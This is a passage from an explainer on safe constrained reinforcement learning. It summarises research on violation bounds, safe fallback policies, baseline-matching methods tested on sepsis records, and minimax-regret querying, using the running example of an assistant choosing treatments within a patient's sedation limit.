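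Zuo and He prove that the total violation and the total reward lost relative to the best policy both grow at most roughly in proportion to √*T* over *T* episodes. Training for 100 times as many episodes therefore makes the bound on the average violation per episode about ten times smaller. The theorems cover the pessimistic and optimistic limits but not the blends, although they expect the extension to be straightforward. Because both limits have the same √*T* rate, it does not show how much safer the pessimistic one is.

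The environment supplies samples of the limit when a car reaches an unfamiliar road or a clinical trial tests a new drug, but Anna would have to supply them herself by repeatedly naming a number. The formula for ζ is also very conservative. With one decision a day, three treatments and 95% confidence, ζ falls to 1 hour only after about 35,000 samples for a treatment, which is more than 90 years of daily answers. If her limit is 4 hours on some days and 8 on others, an assistant that doesn't record which kind of day it is will learn the average.

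The total violation can also hide breaches, since an episode 3 hours below the limit cancels one 3 hours above it. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count only the excesses. They tighten the limit by a margin that shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−1/6), where *t* is the episode number, and prove that the total excess then stays nearly constant however long training lasts. The margin has to shrink this slowly because it must cover the error in each episode separately, now that episodes below the limit no longer offset those above it.

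This protection reduces reward. The bound on total lost reward grows in proportion to *T*^(5/6), so halving the bound on average loss per episode takes 64 times as many episodes. The "nearly constant" violation may also be large, because the proof assumes worst-case violation during an initial period when the margin may be too wide for any policy to satisfy.

In experiments on small random problems with 20 states, the method kept violations near zero, while two other methods oscillated and accumulated violations. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical margin was too conservative. The experiments therefore support using a shrinking margin, though they did not test the one in the proof. The method also limits only the average, so Anna could still exceed her daily limit on some days.

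### Starting from something safe

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may break the limit slightly, from strict feasibility, where it may not break it at all. A user with a firm limit needs strict feasibility during learning as well as in the final policy. Methods that offer this usually assume the designer already knows one safe option.

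Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, study a simpler problem without states. The program chooses a list of numbers, such as the doses of two drugs, and has to respect several linear limits that it does not know. It starts from a point that satisfies all of them and repeats these steps:

1. Test points a small distance *r*₀ from the current one in each direction, several times each, and record noisy measurements of how far each point is from every limit.
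2. Fit the limits to all the measurements so far.
3. Move part of the way towards the point that looks best within the fitted limits.

With high probability, every point the program moves to is within the true limits. The number of measurements grows with the square of the number of doses. Halving the error in the solution takes four times as many measurements with exact information about how each dose affects the objective, and 16 times as many with only noisy estimates.

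The test points may exceed the limits by up to *r*₀, so if Anna had to take each test dose, the method could break her limit while finding it. The method also requires the distance between a dose and the limit, which a label of "safe" or "unsafe" does not provide. In related work on one-step choices, *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) notes that an early version required the constraint to hold only in expectation, and that later versions satisfied it with high probability.

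For problems with states and several objectives, Li and colleagues in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* use a safe policy as a fallback. Their algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, so that it explores, and costs pessimistically. Let *c̄* be the upper estimate of a new policy's cost, *c*₀ the known cost of the safe policy and *d* the limit. If *c̄* exceeds *d*, the algorithm runs the safe policy instead of the new one with probability

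$$\psi = \frac{\bar{c}-d}{\bar{c}-c_0}$$

The expected cost is then at most (1 − ψ)*c̄* + ψ*c*₀ = *d*. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during learning is within the limit.

For Anna, None is a safe policy with a cost of 0. If the new policy is Strong and its upper estimate is 10 hours, ψ is 0.4. The algorithm then gives None on 40% of days and Strong on the rest. This is the mixture that breaks her daily limit on 60% of days, because "zero violation" here means only that the average never exceeds the limit. The method could count days above 6 hours instead, but only if the designer allowed a few of them, because it relies on Slater's condition.

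The distance between the safe policy and the limit affects how fast the algorithm learns. Part of the algorithm's bound on lost reward is proportional to 1/(*d* − *c*₀)², so that part is 36 times larger if the known safe policy causes 5 hours of sedation than if it causes none. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm first runs that policy to measure the cost. If the designer knows no safe policy, the algorithm must search for one, and the guarantee weakens to a fixed cap on total violation.

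Li and colleagues assume that the limit is known. A designer who has only an estimate can enter a pessimistic limit, but the guarantee that this limit is strict enough and the guarantee that the policy stays within it can both fail. If each fails with probability 5%, the chance that at least one fails is up to 10%.

### Matching a baseline on every objective

Another kind of protection uses no estimate of the user's limit at all. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, start from recorded data and the policy that produced it, called the baseline. The user chooses weights λₖ for the objectives, and the program looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum that also does about as well as the baseline on each objective separately:

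$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_k \lambda_k J_k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \ \text{ for every } k\big) > 1-\delta$$

Here π_b is the baseline, ζ is now the loss that the user tolerates on an objective, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger loss. Badly chosen weights may then prevent an improvement, but they should not make any objective noticeably worse.

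One version of the method enforces this in every state. It allows only small changes to the baseline where data are scarce, and it requires the new choice of actions to look no worse than the baseline's on any objective. Another version uses part of the data to find a policy and the rest to test it. It accepts the policy only if a cautious estimate of every objective passes the test.

Satija and colleagues tested both on records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely used in similar cases. The doctors' policy scored 64.8 for survival (higher is better) and 13.6 for rare treatments (lower is better). The table shows the estimated scores of the learned policies in the same order, using the first version of the method.

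| Weights on survival and on avoiding rare treatments | Weighted sum alone | With the baseline requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 97.7, 27.6 | 66.1, 13.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 87.2, 2.4 | 86.8, 2.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 58.3, 0.04 | 76.1, 0.07 |

When the weights ignored one objective, optimizing the weighted sum gave worse results on that objective than the doctors achieved. The baseline requirement prevented this, but it made almost no difference when the weights were equal. The survival score of 97.7 is also doubtful, because that policy relies on treatments with few records. All the scores are estimates from past data, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use on patients.

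The proven guarantee is much looser than these results. Under it, the first version could lose up to ε*v*/(1 − γ) on each objective, where ε controls how far the policy may depart from the baseline and *v* is the highest possible value. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and *v* = 100, it could lose up to 100 points on a survival scale that runs from −100 to 100.

The protection also depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is Mild and the assistant keeps to one treatment. Strong causes more sedation and None gives less relief, so only Mild passes the test, whatever the weights. This protects Anna from a weight that would have selected Strong. But if the assistant may mix treatments, the coin toss between None and Strong also passes, because on average it causes the same sedation as Mild and gives more relief. To prevent this, the designer must include days above 6 hours as an objective.

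If the baseline is Strong, Mild fails the requirement because it gives less relief, so the assistant has to keep giving Anna the treatment she refuses. If the baseline is None, any sedation counts as a deterioration, so she never gets relief. In both cases the designer needs Anna's own limit instead of a comparison with current practice. Satija and colleagues explain that their method can also handle absolute limits, and that it returns "no solution found" when the data cannot support the guarantee.

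### Choosing the next question

The assistant still has to ask Anna questions with any of these methods, but it can choose them based on how the answers could affect her treatment. Her answers so far put her limit between 5 hours and just under 10, which is enough while the hospital has only the three original treatments.

Suppose the hospital adds two treatments, one with 5 points of relief and 7 hours of sedation, and one with 7 points and 8 hours. The best treatment now depends on which of the remaining limits is correct.

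| Anna's limit | Best treatment | Relief lost by staying with Mild |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to just under 7 hours | Mild | 0 |
| 7 to just under 8 hours | The 7-hour treatment | 1 |
| 8 to just under 10 hours | The 8-hour treatment | 3 |

If the assistant gives her only what her answers permit, it stays with Mild for now, and she may lose up to 3 points. If it asks whether she would accept 8 hours, a yes gets her the best treatment, and a no leaves a possible loss of at most 1 point. If it first asks about 7 hours, or about 7.5 (the middle of the range), a yes still leaves a possible loss of 2 points. The question about 8 hours is therefore the best one, although it divides the range less evenly.

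This rule, which picks the question with the smallest worst-case loss, is called minimax regret. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, apply it to agents whose actions may have unwanted side effects. Their agent may change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted, so it can ask for permission to change others but cannot treat the user's silence as permission.

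*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) likewise limits its questions to those needed to identify the best permitted option. The rewards are known, but the user's constraints must be learned. In a driving simulation, the method needed far fewer questions than the alternatives. The learned constraints were also more robust to changes in the driving scenario than preferences built into the reward.

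The assistant can stop asking when every limit that fits Anna's answers leads to the same treatment, or when the relief at stake is too small to justify another question. It should ask again when a new treatment falls in the uncertain range, or when her answers contradict each other, which may mean an objective is missing. If she is asleep or too drowsy to answer, it should keep to a treatment she has already accepted. It has more reason to double-check a yes than a no, because mistakenly refusing the 8-hour treatment loses her at most 3 points of relief, while mistakenly accepting it may lead the assistant to break her limit every day.

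### When caution leaves no feasible policy

Suppose Anna also insists on at least 4 points of relief a day. The assistant estimates her sedation limit at 6 hours, subtracts a margin of 1.645 hours and enforces a limit of 4.36 hours. This rules out Mild, even though Mild meets both of her real demands. The treatment None gives too little relief, so no treatment passes.

The designer can check whether the cautious limit is the reason no treatment passed by repeating the search with the optimistic limit, here 7.64 hours. Mild passes with that limit, so the assistant should ask Anna about it. If she insisted on 5 points of relief instead, no treatment would pass even with the optimistic limit, so a better estimate of the limit probably wouldn't help.

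Existing methods handle this situation differently. Zuo and He assume it does not arise, since their guarantee for the pessimistic limit requires a policy that meets that limit by some margin. The algorithm of Li and colleagues runs its known safe policy when its estimates leave no feasible alternative. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, an agent that has no policy it knows to be safe asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Their method builds on irreducible infeasible sets, which are groups of constraints that cannot all be met together but can be if any one is dropped. For Anna, the enforced sedation limit and the minimum relief form such a set, so asking about either could help, but asking about her appetite could not.

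Better cost estimates can also reduce unnecessary caution. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues report that existing methods for safe exploration often produce overly conservative policies. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adjusts its caution to the uncertainty of the network that estimates costs. It kept rewards competitive or higher while reducing safety violations by about 40%, which is still far from a guarantee.

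If the designer raises τ in the blended limit until some treatment passes, Anna would get a treatment that she had never accepted and that the assistant merely could not rule out. Falling back on None would leave her in pain. The designer should therefore ask her in advance which treatment she wants while a question is unresolved.
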